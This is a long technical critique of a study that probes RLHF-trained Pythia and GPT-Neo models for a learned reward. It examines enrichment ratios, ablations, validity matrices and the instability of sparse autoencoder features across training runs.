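The paper's own examples leave the question open. Marks and colleagues print the GPT-Neo probe's predictions for thirty words, which give a tau of about 0.5, compared with 0.023 for the full list. They describe the words as random samples, but most form pairs of opposites such as "friend" and "foe" or "won" and "lost", so the selection can hardly be random. Nearly all the agreement comes from separating positive words from negative ones. Among the sixteen positive words, the probe puts 48 pairs in VADER's order and 54 in the reverse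 order. It gives its highest score, 3.4, to "won", and only 1.3 to "masterpiece".

A separate test on negative words alone gave taus of 0.020, 0.104 and 0.097 for Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo, with p-values of 0.73, 0.081 and 0.078. So whichever of the conflicting results is right, the probes seem to distinguish good words from bad ones but barely track how good or bad the words are. This is the expected result for targets with reliable signs but unreliable sizes. Distinguishing good words from bad ones is weak evidence of a learned reward, because a language model can do it without reward training.

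Marks and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak correlations. A linear regression on five MLP layers, trained on imbalanced data, may not manage a task as fine-grained as predicting each word's rating, even if the policy has learned the lexicon well. Or the policy may not have learned the finer ratings. As evidence for this, they cite a plot for Pythia-160m in which the probe makes smaller errors on words that the policy writes more often. PPO only reinforces words that the policy writes, so the policy plausibly learned little about rare ones. But words that are common in film reviews probably also appear in more of the triples, so the smaller errors could also come from the probe having more training examples of those words.

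### Near-perfect accuracy on the other tasks

For the policies trained with DPO, the contrast between positive and negative texts required more than a single word. Marks and colleagues had Llama 3 8B grade texts from HH-RLHF for toxicity, danger and bias, then generated positive, neutral and negative rewrites. They averaged the distances over all the tokens in each text and trained a logistic regression to classify the text as positive or negative. Every probe was at least 99.8% accurate on test data.

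This task is much easier than the VADER one, so these numbers are less impressive than they look beside the VADER correlations. Because a distance cannot be negative, the sign of the target is the sign that Marks and colleagues assigned to the rewrite. The probe therefore has to distinguish harmful rewrites from harmless ones, which probably differ in vocabulary and tone, and perhaps in length. A classifier that counts words might do nearly as well, but the study does not include such a baseline.

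The toxicity task is an accidental control. Its texts come from the same procedure, but the positive and negative labels are swapped because this training rewards toxicity. For a logistic regression, swapping the labels only reverses the signs of the weights. The probes scored between 99.90% and 100% on policies trained to be harmless, and between 99.80% and 99.90% on policies trained to be toxic. They separated the two kinds of text almost equally well in both groups, even though the policies had learned from opposite preferences. This suggests that the accuracy depends much more on the texts than on the feedback.

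Marks and colleagues also plotted the probe's inputs for GPT-Neo and found that the main direction separating the two classes accounts for 97% of the variance. They take this as a sign that the data contain enough structure for accurate classification. But a learned reward is unlikely to account for that much variance, and a broad difference between the two kinds of rewrite is a more likely explanation.

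The feature check covers only the policies trained on VADER. It therefore leaves out the most accurate probes and tests only probes whose predictions barely correlate with the reward.

### Comparing the probe with GPT-4's choices

GPT-4 described the features that matched most closely between the two dictionaries. In the earlier version, these were thirty features from each of the five layers, or 150 per policy. Descriptions from a related experiment include "film-related content and reviews" and "expressions of negative sentiment or criticism in the document", while others refer to hyphenated words and the beginnings of sentences. GPT-4 then used a one-line description of the training task to judge which features were relevant. The 150 features are between 4% and 6% of the entries in the five smaller dictionaries, so the comparison does not cover most of the features that the probe reads.

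Two of the paper's authors tested GPT-4's descriptions of forty features on Pythia-70m. For each feature, they saw the texts on which it was most active and chose between GPT-4's description, three descriptions of other features, and "none of the above". One picked GPT-4's description for 67.5% of the features and the other for 70%, compared with 25% for a random choice among the four descriptions. The descriptions clearly contain information, but each annotator rejected them for roughly a third of the features. The test did not check whether features were correctly judged relevant to the reward, and the comparison depends on that judgement.

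Marks and colleagues selected the inputs for which the probe predicted a value above 3, close to the maximum of 4. They calculated how often each feature was active on these strongly positive inputs, then averaged these frequencies separately over the relevant features and over the whole dictionary. The enrichment ratio is the first average divided by the second.

| | Relevant features | Average feature | Enrichment ratio |
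|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 19.0% | 9.1% | 2.1 |
| Pythia-160m | 19.7% | 4.1% | 4.8 |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 13.9% | 4.2% | 3.3 |

Marks and colleagues write in the text that the relevant features are two to three times as likely to go along with positive predictions. That range fits only Pythia-70m, and the other two ratios are higher. The text therefore understates their result, which looks like a slip. They do not report how many features GPT-4 judged relevant or how much the percentages varied between features, so we can't tell how precise the ratios are.

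The ratio also does not measure whether the probe relies on a feature. A feature that responds to film reviews in general might be active on 20% of strongly positive inputs and 20% of strongly negative ones. It could have no effect on the probe's predictions and still raise the average for relevant features. Comparing its activity on strongly positive and strongly negative inputs would reveal the problem, because a feature that supports positive predictions should be active mainly on the positive inputs.

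General differences in how often features are active could produce the whole effect. Suppose 80% of a dictionary's features are almost never active, and the rest are active on 20% of all inputs, good or bad. The average feature is then active on about 4% of inputs. If GPT-4 can recognise a feature as relevant only when the feature is active on enough of the text it is shown, the relevant features will come from the active group and average 20%. The enrichment ratio will be 5, although no feature has anything to do with sentiment. These invented figures are very close to the real ones for Pythia-160m. The matching step makes such a bias more likely, since two SAEs will probably agree more often on common patterns than on rare ones.

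To rule this out, one could pair each relevant feature with an irrelevant one that is equally active over all the reviews, and check whether the relevant one is still more active on strongly positive inputs. The study reports no such comparison. The comparison could conceivably have raised the ratios, because GPT-4 may have counted features for criticism as relevant, and these ought to be mostly inactive on positive text, which would lower the average for relevant features.

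Another difficulty is that only one of the sixteen positive words among GPT-Neo's printed predictions, "won", exceeds the cut-off of 3, while "best", "amazing" and "masterpiece" all fall well below it. The strongly positive inputs for this policy may therefore be an odd selection of text with little connection to high reward. A high enrichment ratio evidently does not require a probe that predicts the reward well, since GPT-Neo has a ratio of 3.3 despite having the weakest correlation with VADER of the three.

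### Ablating the relevant features

Marks and colleagues then ablated the features that GPT-4 had judged relevant and had each policy complete 1,000 thirty-token openings. If GPT-4 had chosen well, the completions should have received lower rewards.

| | Starting model | After training | After ablation | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.26 | 2.07 | 1.96 | 6% |
| Pythia-160m | −0.27 | 1.95 | 1.69 | 12% |
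| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.68 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0% |

They describe performance as "consistent or worse" in all cases and take this as support for GPT-4's choices. But that description would fit whether or not the ablation had an effect. Compared with the starting models' rewards, the ablation removed at most an eighth of the reward that training had added. For GPT-Neo it removed none, even though the features had passed the comparison with the probe.

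Pythia-70m's loss of 0.11, the smaller of the two, may be due to chance. The paper does not report how much the reward varies between completions, which is needed to judge this. If the standard deviation is 1, the difference between two means, each over 1,000 completions, has a standard error of about 0.045, and a loss of 0.11 would be fairly convincing. If the standard deviation is 2, that loss could easily be chance, but Pythia-160m's loss of 0.26 would still be hard to explain that way.

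Even a real loss might have little to do with the reward. Marks and colleagues did not ablate the same number of random features for comparison, and removing almost any active features from a small language model could make its text worse. Reconstruction errors might also contribute. The rewards before ablation are identical to the ordinary scores of the trained policies, so the runs without ablation apparently did not pass through an SAE. If the ablated runs replaced each MLP's activations with an SAE reconstruction, that replacement caused some of the loss.

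The effect could be weak even if GPT-4 chose well, because other features may carry the same information and most features in each dictionary were never candidates. If the relevant group included features for criticism, removing them could raise the reward and offset the drop from removing features for praise. Ablating the two kinds of feature separately would have shown whether this happened. The results give modest evidence that the chosen features affect the reward in Pythia-160m, weaker evidence in Pythia-70m, and no evidence in GPT-Neo.

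Marks and colleagues do not explain how the policies produce rewarded text, which they list as a significant limitation, because their method does not show how the features relate to one another or affect the expected feedback. In the earlier version, they also call for stricter validation and tests on larger models.

### Film opinions before training

The study does include one comparison with a starting model, in a side experiment that first appeared in a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained Pythia-70m on a different reward, a DistilBERT classifier's score for positive sentiment. They trained SAEs on the network before and after this training and took the ten best-matched features from each of five layers. GPT-4 mentioned opinions or reviews of films in its descriptions of 21 of the 50 features in the trained policy, including eight of the ten in layer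 4. In the starting model, 13 of the 50 descriptions concerned sentiment in film reviews.

The count of relevant features was more than 50% higher with reward training, but the samples of 50 are small enough that chance could explain the difference. If the 34 film-opinion features and the 66 others were split at random into two groups of 50, the number of film-opinion features in each group would differ by at least eight about 14% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Even this calculation overstates the evidence for an increase, because it treats features in the same network as independent draws. The two counts may also use different criteria, since a feature for reviews in general would fit the description of the first count but not necessarily that of the second.

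Marks and colleagues thought it highly improbable that 13 of 50 sampled features in a general language model would represent opinions about films, and they suspected the choice of texts was responsible. GPT-4 saw the features' activity only on film reviews, so it could not distinguish a feature for negative opinions of any kind from one for negative opinions of films. They concluded that they could not establish from the data that the policy had properly internalised its reward, and they planned to use more varied texts. They also tried scoring the descriptions by summing the absolute VADER ratings of their words, but called this "fairly primitive" and doubted that 150 features were a representative sample.

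If the true proportions were 26% and 42%, as in this sample, a study would need roughly 135 features from each network to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. The five smaller dictionaries for Pythia-70m contain 2,560 entries, so there were enough features to describe.

The published enrichment ratios cover only trained policies, so they do not show whether reward training contributed to them. In the side experiment, a quarter of the best-matched features already appeared to concern film opinions before any reward training. GPT-4 would therefore probably find many relevant features in a starting model, and those features might be more active than average on positive reviews. Repeating the comparison on the starting models would have taken little computation, since training an SAE for all five layers took about four hours on one GPU.

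## What agreement between two methods shows

The policies that Marks and colleagues tested had enrichment ratios from 2.1 to 4.8, but differences in how often features are active could explain ratios of that size. Before treating such a ratio as evidence, a researcher has to define what it means for a probe to rely on a feature and estimate the overlap expected by chance. Even a large overlap supports the claim that the probe reads a learned reward only if nothing else made the two methods agree.

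### Which features a probe relies on

A linear probe may give a large weight to a feature that contains only noise, because this cancels the same noise in a feature that also carries the reward. Choosing the features with the largest weights may therefore pick out some that don't carry the reward. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains how this problem arises in brain recordings.

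The feature that contains only noise can even get the larger weight. In one of their examples, the first of two channels in a recording averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while the second averages 0 in both. Within each condition, the two channels correlate at about −0.77. The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, using this correlation to cancel some of the variation in the first channel. Its output correlates with the condition at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second.

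Haufe and colleagues therefore separate the weights, which extract a quantity, from the pattern, which describes how strongly that quantity shows up in each channel. For a probe with prediction $\hat{y}$, the pattern value of feature $j$ is

$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \hat{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y})}$$

where $x_j$ is the feature's strength. With one feature for reward plus noise and one for the noise, the weights are (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0), as it should be. Weights are a safe substitute only when the features are uncorrelated and vary by the same amount. Features for praise and for recommendations will hardly be uncorrelated in film reviews.

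The pattern has its own weakness. In the four reviews that praise comedies and pan horror films, all three features rise and fall together. The pattern is therefore (1, 1, 1) for every accurate probe, including the one that reads only positive words. It includes features that merely accompany the prediction, whether or not the probe reads them. Multiplying the two quantities avoids both mistakes in these examples:

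$$c_j = w_j a_j, \qquad \sum_j c_j = 1$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$, and $c_j$ is the share of the variance in the probe's predictions that comes through that feature. The noise feature has a share of 0 because its pattern value is 0, and the comedy feature has a share of 0 in the word probe because its weight is 0. The probe would do worse without the noise feature, so a feature with a share of 0 can still be useful. Shares can also be negative, and they are unstable when two features are nearly identical. But they are a better guide than weights to where the predicted quantity comes from.

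### Overlap and chance

Suppose an SAE has 1,000 features. A second method labels 50 of them relevant to the reward, and the researcher lists the 40 with the largest shares in the probe. If the two lists are unrelated, the expected overlap is 2 features, or 5% of the probe's 40. An overlap of 10 would be five times that number, and unrelated lists would overlap this much only about once in 100,000 tries.

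The enrichment ratio measures the same excess by comparing two rates. The probe picks 20% of the relevant features (10 of 50) and 4% of the whole dictionary (40 of 1,000), for a ratio of 5. It picks 3.2% of the 950 other features, and using that rate instead gives a ratio of 6.3, so a ratio means little unless the paper names the comparison group.

Both calculations assume that the probe would otherwise pick any feature with equal probability. Suppose instead that relevant features are active three times as often as the rest, and that the probe favours features in proportion to their activity. The 50 relevant features then count as 150 against 950 for the others, and the expected overlap is about

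$$40 \times \frac{150}{150 + 950} \approx 5.5$$

Ten shared features are now only 1.8 times the expected number, and ten or more would occur by chance about 3% of the time. A researcher who tries ten layers or cut-offs and reports the best one has about a one-in-four chance of finding such an overlap by luck, if the attempts are independent. In practice, activity levels vary continuously, so no simple formula applies. A researcher can instead draw many random sets of 50 features with the same activity levels as the relevant ones, and count how many features in each set the probe picks.

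Overlap also counts every feature equally. The ten shared features might account for 90% of the variance in the probe's predictions or only 5%, and at 5% the probe mostly reads something the other method did not identify. Adding up the ten features' shares $c_j$ would give the actual percentage.

If the second method produces a direction instead of a list, the usual measure is cosine similarity:

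$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The probe's pattern across the coordinates of the activation is the vector to compare with an SAE's dictionary entry, because the entry describes how a feature shows up in the activation, not how to extract it.

Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. This is a poor baseline for judging a cosine of 0.2 between a probe and a reward feature, because activations do not spread out evenly. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compared four measures of how far language models share representations across languages. The measures disagreed across 21 models, and the paper attributes the disagreement to anisotropy, the tendency of representations to cluster in a narrow cone. Directions inside a cone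 resemble one another whatever they represent. For example, if two directions each combine a common part with an unrelated part of the same length, their cosine is 0.5. The cosine between a probe and a reward feature should therefore be compared with the probe's cosines with many irrelevant features from the same layer.

### From agreement to a learned reward

If the overlap survives these corrections, the argument that the probe reads a learned reward has four premises:

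1. The two methods agree beyond chance.
2. Their errors are independent.
3. A common quantity best explains the agreement.
4. That quantity is the learned reward.

Scientists often treat agreement between different methods as evidence. Jean Perrin helped persuade physicists that molecules exist by showing that very different methods gave similar values for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance.

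The claim that the methods agree beyond chance depends on how the researcher drew up the lists as well as on the arithmetic. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) examines the automated scores that researchers use to judge how interpretable SAE features are, and finds that choices in the scoring procedure account for more of the variation than the design of the SAE does. A different judging model or prompt might well produce a different list of relevant features, and a researcher could keep adjusting them until the lists matched. The best safeguard is to fix the procedure in advance and repeat it with several judges. If the overlap is high with all of them, it does not depend on a lucky choice of judge.

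### Shared errors

The most serious objection to the check is that the two methods' errors may not be independent. If the probe and the second method both respond to positive words, they will pick the same features whether or not the policy has learned anything about its reward.

A likelihood ratio measures how much this weakens the evidence. It is the probability of agreement if the probe reads a learned reward, divided by the probability of agreement if it does not. The odds after the check are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. The numbers in this table are invented.

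| | Independent errors | Shared response to positive words |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of agreement if the probe reads a learned reward | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of agreement if it does not | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Likelihood ratio | 9 | 1.1 |
| Confidence after agreement, starting from 50% | 90% | 53% |
| Confidence after disagreement, starting from 50% | 10% | 33% |

With independent errors, agreement raises the researcher's confidence from 50% to 90%. With the shared response, agreement raises it only to 53%. Disagreement is more informative than agreement in that case, because it is unlikely either way but twice as likely if no reward was learned. A researcher who gives even odds to a shared response should average the two probabilities of agreement if no reward was learned, 0.1 and 0.8, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2 and a confidence of 67%.

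Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, study such cases with a more detailed model. Each source of evidence is either reliable and reports the truth, or biased and gives the same report whatever the truth is. If a source has a 60% chance of being reliable, a 20% chance of always reporting yes and a 20% chance of always reporting no, a single yes has a likelihood ratio of 4 (0.8 against 0.2). Two sources whose reliability is independent have a combined ratio of 16 if both report yes. But if one common fact makes both reliable or both biased in the same way, as when a second method inherits every fault of the probe, the second report always matches the first and the ratio stays at 4.

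Claveau and Grenier prove that, in this model, two positive reports are always more convincing when their sources' reliabilities are independent, other things being equal. But testing different consequences of a hypothesis does not always help. For example, one language model might judge both whether the probe's features have reward-related descriptions and whether their example texts look highly rewarded. Suppose each consequence holds half the time if the probe reads a learned reward, and a tenth of the time if it does not. With the same 60% reliability as before, two positive reports about a single consequence have a likelihood ratio of 1.9, while two about separate consequences have a ratio of 1.7. Both consequences would hold only a quarter of the time even if the hypothesis were true, so two positive reports suggest more strongly that the judge approves everything. Claveau and Grenier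 conclude that the preference for varied evidence is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

Their model assumes that a biased source is completely uninformative. That assumption is too strong for most probes, because a probe that partly follows positive words still carries some information about a reward for recommending films. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) drops the assumption.

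If three statistical methods analyse the same ordinary data and agree on a feature, that is much weaker support for the feature's effect than a single ablation, because such data can't show what the output depends on. In an example that Guo and colleagues picked out after seeing their results, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Ablating the feature that one statistical method ranked first barely changed this, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%.

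The best defence of the check is that the two methods need to be only partly independent. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat independence as a matter of degree. Reliability, the agreement between two very similar ways of measuring the same thing, is at one end, and validity, the agreement between two very different ways, is at the other. Comparing a probe with a set of ablations is much closer to a test of validity than comparing two probes trained on different halves of the same reviews, which tests little more than reliability.

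Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that formal accounts of independence miss what makes diverse evidence useful. In Schupbach's account, a new method adds something if it distinguishes the hypothesis from a rival explanation that the earlier evidence did not rule out. Researchers can use this test to choose the second method. If the rival explanation is answer length, ablations on pairs of equal length are more useful than another dataset in which long answers usually win. If it is positive words, the second method should use reviews such as "not great, not lovely", where the words are positive but the review is negative. The two methods can still share an SAE or a judge, as long as the shared part would not make them agree if the rival explanation were true.

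### One quantity or several

Independent methods can also agree on a list of features that do not represent a single quantity. Of the ten shared features in the earlier example, four might respond to praise, three to length and three to the phrases that end a review. The agreement would show that both methods are good at finding correlates of reward, but it would give no reason to think that the policy combines them into one quantity.

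Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, suggest treating the choice of unit, whether a neuron, a feature or a larger population, as a hypothesis to test. They point out that researchers can decode task variables from a population of neurons in the prefrontal cortex even after excluding the neurons that respond selectively to those variables. A similar test for reward would remove the ten shared features and refit the probe. If the new probe does as well as the old one, the information is also available outside those features. Counting shared features works best when the network concentrates a quantity in a few directions. *Position* (2026) lists such concentration among the assumptions researchers make when they use probes.

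New texts can also help distinguish a common quantity from a mixture of correlates. If the shared features track a common quantity, they should move together when the reward changes, even if the wording and length change in other ways. Features that track praise and length should separate in short, enthusiastic reviews. If the ten features pass this test, a common quantity is a much better explanation than a coincidence of separate correlates.

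### Reward or sentiment

The quantity both methods detect might still be sentiment rather than reward. Their independence does not rule this out, because two methods that detected sentiment perfectly would agree without sharing any errors. A researcher needs evidence that the methods agree about reward in particular.

Campbell and Fiske developed their matrix for this kind of problem. Psychologists had often supported a new personality test by showing that it correlated with another test of the same trait, which is called convergent validity. Campbell and Fiske argued that a test must also have discriminant validity, meaning that it does not correlate too strongly with tests of other traits. In a 1934 study they reviewed, schoolchildren rated one another and also took a word-association test. The ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only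 0.13 with the word-association measure of courtesy. The children's ratings evidently depended much more on the method than on courtesy.

To see how this works for a reward probe, take the developer who rewards reviews for recommending the film. The two traits are reward and sentiment, and the two methods are probing and ablation. A researcher fits one probe to the reward and another to sentiment, then records each feature's share in both. Next the researcher ablates each feature in the policy and measures how much the new reviews lose in reward and, according to a separate classifier, in positive sentiment. Every feature now has four scores, and the matrix contains the correlations between those scores across all the features. These are invented numbers that would support the reward reading:

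| | Reward, by probe | Sentiment, by probe | Reward, by ablation | Sentiment, by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, by probe | (0.90) | | | |
| Sentiment, by probe | 0.45 | (0.90) | | |
| Reward, by ablation | **0.60** | 0.25 | (0.85) | |
| Sentiment, by ablation | 0.20 | **0.55** | 0.40 | (0.85) |

The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, which come from repeating a measurement on fresh texts. The bold numbers are correlations between measurements of the same trait by different methods. Campbell and Fiske require each of these to be clearly above zero and to exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods (0.25 and 0.20). A stricter requirement is that each also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method (0.45 and 0.40), which few of the psychological tests they examined could meet. Their last requirement is that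 the traits relate to one another in the same way whatever the method. Checking this would need a third trait, such as length, because two traits have only one relationship to compare.

If both methods were tracking sentiment instead of reward, the 0.60 might not change, but the 0.25 and 0.20 would rise to about that level, because the reward probe would match the ablation results for sentiment as well as those for reward. The basic check calculates only the 0.60, so a researcher using it could not tell whether the methods were tracking reward or sentiment. Psychologists made this mistake with a test of social intelligence. Its subtests for memory, comprehension and vocabulary correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but they correlated at 0.29 to 0.40 with subtests of mental alertness that used a different method. These scores gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate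 ability.

The matrix also helps when probing and ablation both favour features that are often active. This shared bias may raise all four correlations between the methods by, say, 0.2. The bold values would then look more impressive, at 0.80 and 0.75, but the others would also rise, to 0.45 and 0.40. The gap between the bold values and the others would stay the same, which is why Campbell and Fiske recommend judging validity by that gap.

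Recent studies have found similar problems in AI research. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to examine 56 benchmarks with 53 language models. In some cases, benchmarks with the same design, such as the same answer format, ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks for the same concept did. BBQ-accuracy, a social bias benchmark, agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In interpretability, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that standard interpretability measures for a vision model's SAE features do not correlate with one another. Low agreement between two methods may therefore result more from the methods than from the features.

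### Holding the reward fixed

A matrix is hard to interpret when the traits are closely related. The VADER reward is a sum of sentiment ratings, so the cross-trait correlations would be high even if every measurement were perfect. A more precise test is to vary sentiment while holding the reward fixed and see whether the probe's prediction changes.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, asks this question about probes for other concepts. The paper starts with a simple demonstration that accuracy cannot answer it. Let $T$ be the target and $N$ an unwanted correlate, both either 0 or 1, and consider two scores:

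$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + 0.5N$$

Every text with $T = 1$ has an $s_2$ of at least 1, and every text with $T = 0$ has an $s_2$ of at most 0.5. Both scores therefore rank every positive text above every negative one, which gives an AUC of 1. Editing $N$ alone changes only $s_2$.

To measure this on real probes, Klein edited texts to change only the unwanted property, then divided the resulting shift in the probe's score by the gap in score between the two target classes. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B predicted whether restaurant reviews praised the service, and in 90% of the training texts, praise for the service went along with praise for the food. Changing only the opinion of the food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap, depending on the probe, although the probes' accuracies were statistically equivalent. For probes that distinguished surgeons' biographies from nurses', changing the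 person's gender moved the score by 9% to 42% of the gap.

Klein also found that the dependence came mainly from the probe's training data. In ordinary product reviews, negation is about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, while the first person is about equally common in both. But when Klein chose training texts in which each property matched the sentiment 90% of the time, the probes typically depended more on the first person (12% to 17% of the gap) than on negation (5% to 6%). Training without the correlation removed most of the consistent shift, though some remained for the restaurant reviews.

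These results make the shared-cause objection a practical concern. A reward probe and a feature-selection rule that use the same texts could both pick up a correlation created by the researcher's choice of texts, even if the network never learned it. The second method therefore needs texts in which reward and sentiment are unrelated, or at least related differently.

Researchers can also choose a better probe before making any comparison. Klein compared the usual choice, the probe with the highest accuracy on development data, with the probe that did best on texts where the target and the unwanted property disagreed. In the biographies, choosing the second probe reduced the effect of gender from 22% to 13% of the gap for Qwen and lowered the AUC by only 0.001. Removing directions associated with the unwanted property before training the probe improved the results further. For a reward probe,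 the disagreeing texts would include glowing reviews that advise against seeing the film and gloomy ones that recommend it.

A researcher can also build on text-only baselines by predicting the reward from sentiment and length, then checking whether adding the probe's score improves the prediction. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), which concerns social measures built from text embeddings, treats such an improvement as part of the main evidence that a measure does not just reflect topic or style.

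The edited texts need checking too. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) notes that tests based on changing the input can produce conclusions that come from the test's own design. Two language models filtered Klein's edits, but their judgments agreed only poorly to moderately. Even among the accepted edits for negation, language-model readers flagged between 12% and 22% as changing the opinion, its strength or a fact, or as leaving the text broken. Changing "not good" to "bad" removes a negation but also sharpens the criticism. An edit to a film review could similarly alter the recommendation along with the sentiment, and the probe's prediction should then change.

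Klein's experiments did not change the language models or test SAE features, so they show what in a text a probe's score tracks, not what reward training taught the network. Calculating the matrix for both the starting model and the policy would help separate the two. If training created or strengthened a reward representation, the gap between 0.60 and 0.25 in the policy should be wider than the gap in the starting model.

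## How far the second method can be trusted

Even a carefully designed comparison inherits the faults of the features it uses, which in most versions of the check come from an SAE. An SAE's dictionary depends partly on its random initialization, and it can look convincing even when the underlying network has learned nothing. These faults matter most when the probe and the dictionary disagree, because the researcher then has to decide which to trust.

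### Dictionaries that change between training runs

A number called the seed determines an SAE's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order but different seeds. An algorithm then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with both cosines at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

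Adding seeds helps slowly, and with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the others. Some of these features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature it was matched with in another dictionary responded to fragments of longer words, and the two had an alignment of only 0.10.

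A new seed doesn't necessarily change the outcome of the check, because the researcher expresses the probe in terms of whichever dictionary they are using. But an enrichment ratio from one dictionary, such as those Marks and colleagues reported, is a single measurement with an unknown spread. Their precaution of using only features that appeared in two dictionaries has some support, since Paulo and Belrose found that features shared by more seeds had better descriptions on average. However, the most frequently active features also recurred most often, which strengthens the suspicion that the matching step favoured features active on all kinds of reviews.

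The design of the SAE also affects stability. L1 SAEs, the standard design in 2023, penalize the sum of feature strengths. They were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep the *k* strongest features for each activation and set the rest to zero. Earlier studies of small L1 SAEs on GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features recurred.

The amount of training data also changes the dictionary, though the usual quality scores barely reflect this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. For a variant of TopK on Gemma-2-2B, the proportion of features shared with the reference rose from 2.2% to 16.9% and then 28.9%, although even the smallest training set gave reconstructions nearly as good as the reference's. For an L1 SAE, the proportion rose from 28.4% to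 47.3%. These numbers may overstate the overlap, because in two of the three matched pairs printed in the paper, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both SAEs had started from the same random weights.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that individual features often differ between runs while the spaces they span mostly do not. Suppose one dictionary has four features at right angles to one another, and another has four equal mixtures of those features with different signs. Each mixture has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with each original feature, so no feature counts as shared, but both sets span the same four-dimensional space. Measuring how much of the probe's direction lies in that space would give the same answer for both dictionaries, whereas counting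 matched features might not.

### A few very large activations

Delisle and Tan also found a more specific cause of instability, which affects the features that ablation ranks highest. In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values at certain tokens, often the first one in the text. A single direction can then account for up to 99.9% of the variance in the activations. A TopK SAE can rebuild this direction from many sets of features, and each seed leads to a different set.

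Ablating one of these features can do a lot of damage for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Suppose the large direction is horizontal, the activation is (100, 0), and the SAE rebuilds it as (50, 50) plus (50, −50). The vertical parts cancel, but ablating the first feature leaves (50, −50), which has a vertical component that the original activation didn't have. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each feature outside the large direction, and this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the whole feature.

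They ranked features by how much worse the model predicted the next token when each was removed. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in a dictionary from another seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. A researcher who picks reward-relevant features by ablation could therefore end up with a list made up largely of these unmatched features. There would be no reason to expect the probe to use them, but the mismatch would look like a failure of the probe. Similar outliers can complicate a search for neurons that represent value.

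Delisle and Tan's main remedy, which they call bypass, removes the large direction before training the SAE and adds it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, bypass raised the proportion of top-50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The feature descriptions often improved too. On Pythia-1.4B, one language model described the 100 highest-ranked features, and another used the descriptions to predict which texts would activate them. Bypass raised the AUC of these predictions from 0.551, barely better than guessing, to 0.732. When the two language models swapped roles, the AUC rose only from 0.669 to 0.743, so the size of the gain depends on which model does which task. On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the scores fell.

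Researchers with an existing SAE can instead exclude every feature whose squared cosine with the large direction is at least 0.01. This removed less than 4% of the features in the affected models, and between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 features recurred. Another option is to add an L1 penalty to a TopK SAE, which raised the proportion of top features that recurred on GPT-2 from 6.4% to 94.9%. With ordinary L1 SAEs, at least 95% recurred in every model without correction.

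The large direction also makes reconstructions look better than they are. One SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside that direction. A reward feature could easily be in the 33% left unexplained.

### Convincing features from random networks

An accurate description does not show that a feature reflects anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge whether marked tokens in new examples activated the feature. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random networks. Scores were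 close to chance in a control that fed the trained network a fresh random vector in place of each token. But random networks scored relatively low at the smallest sizes, including those Marks and colleagues used.

A random network still produces related activations whenever the same word appears, so an SAE can find features for individual words. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if features became more abstract. In random networks, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues conclude only that high average description scores can't establish that an SAE has found something the network learned.

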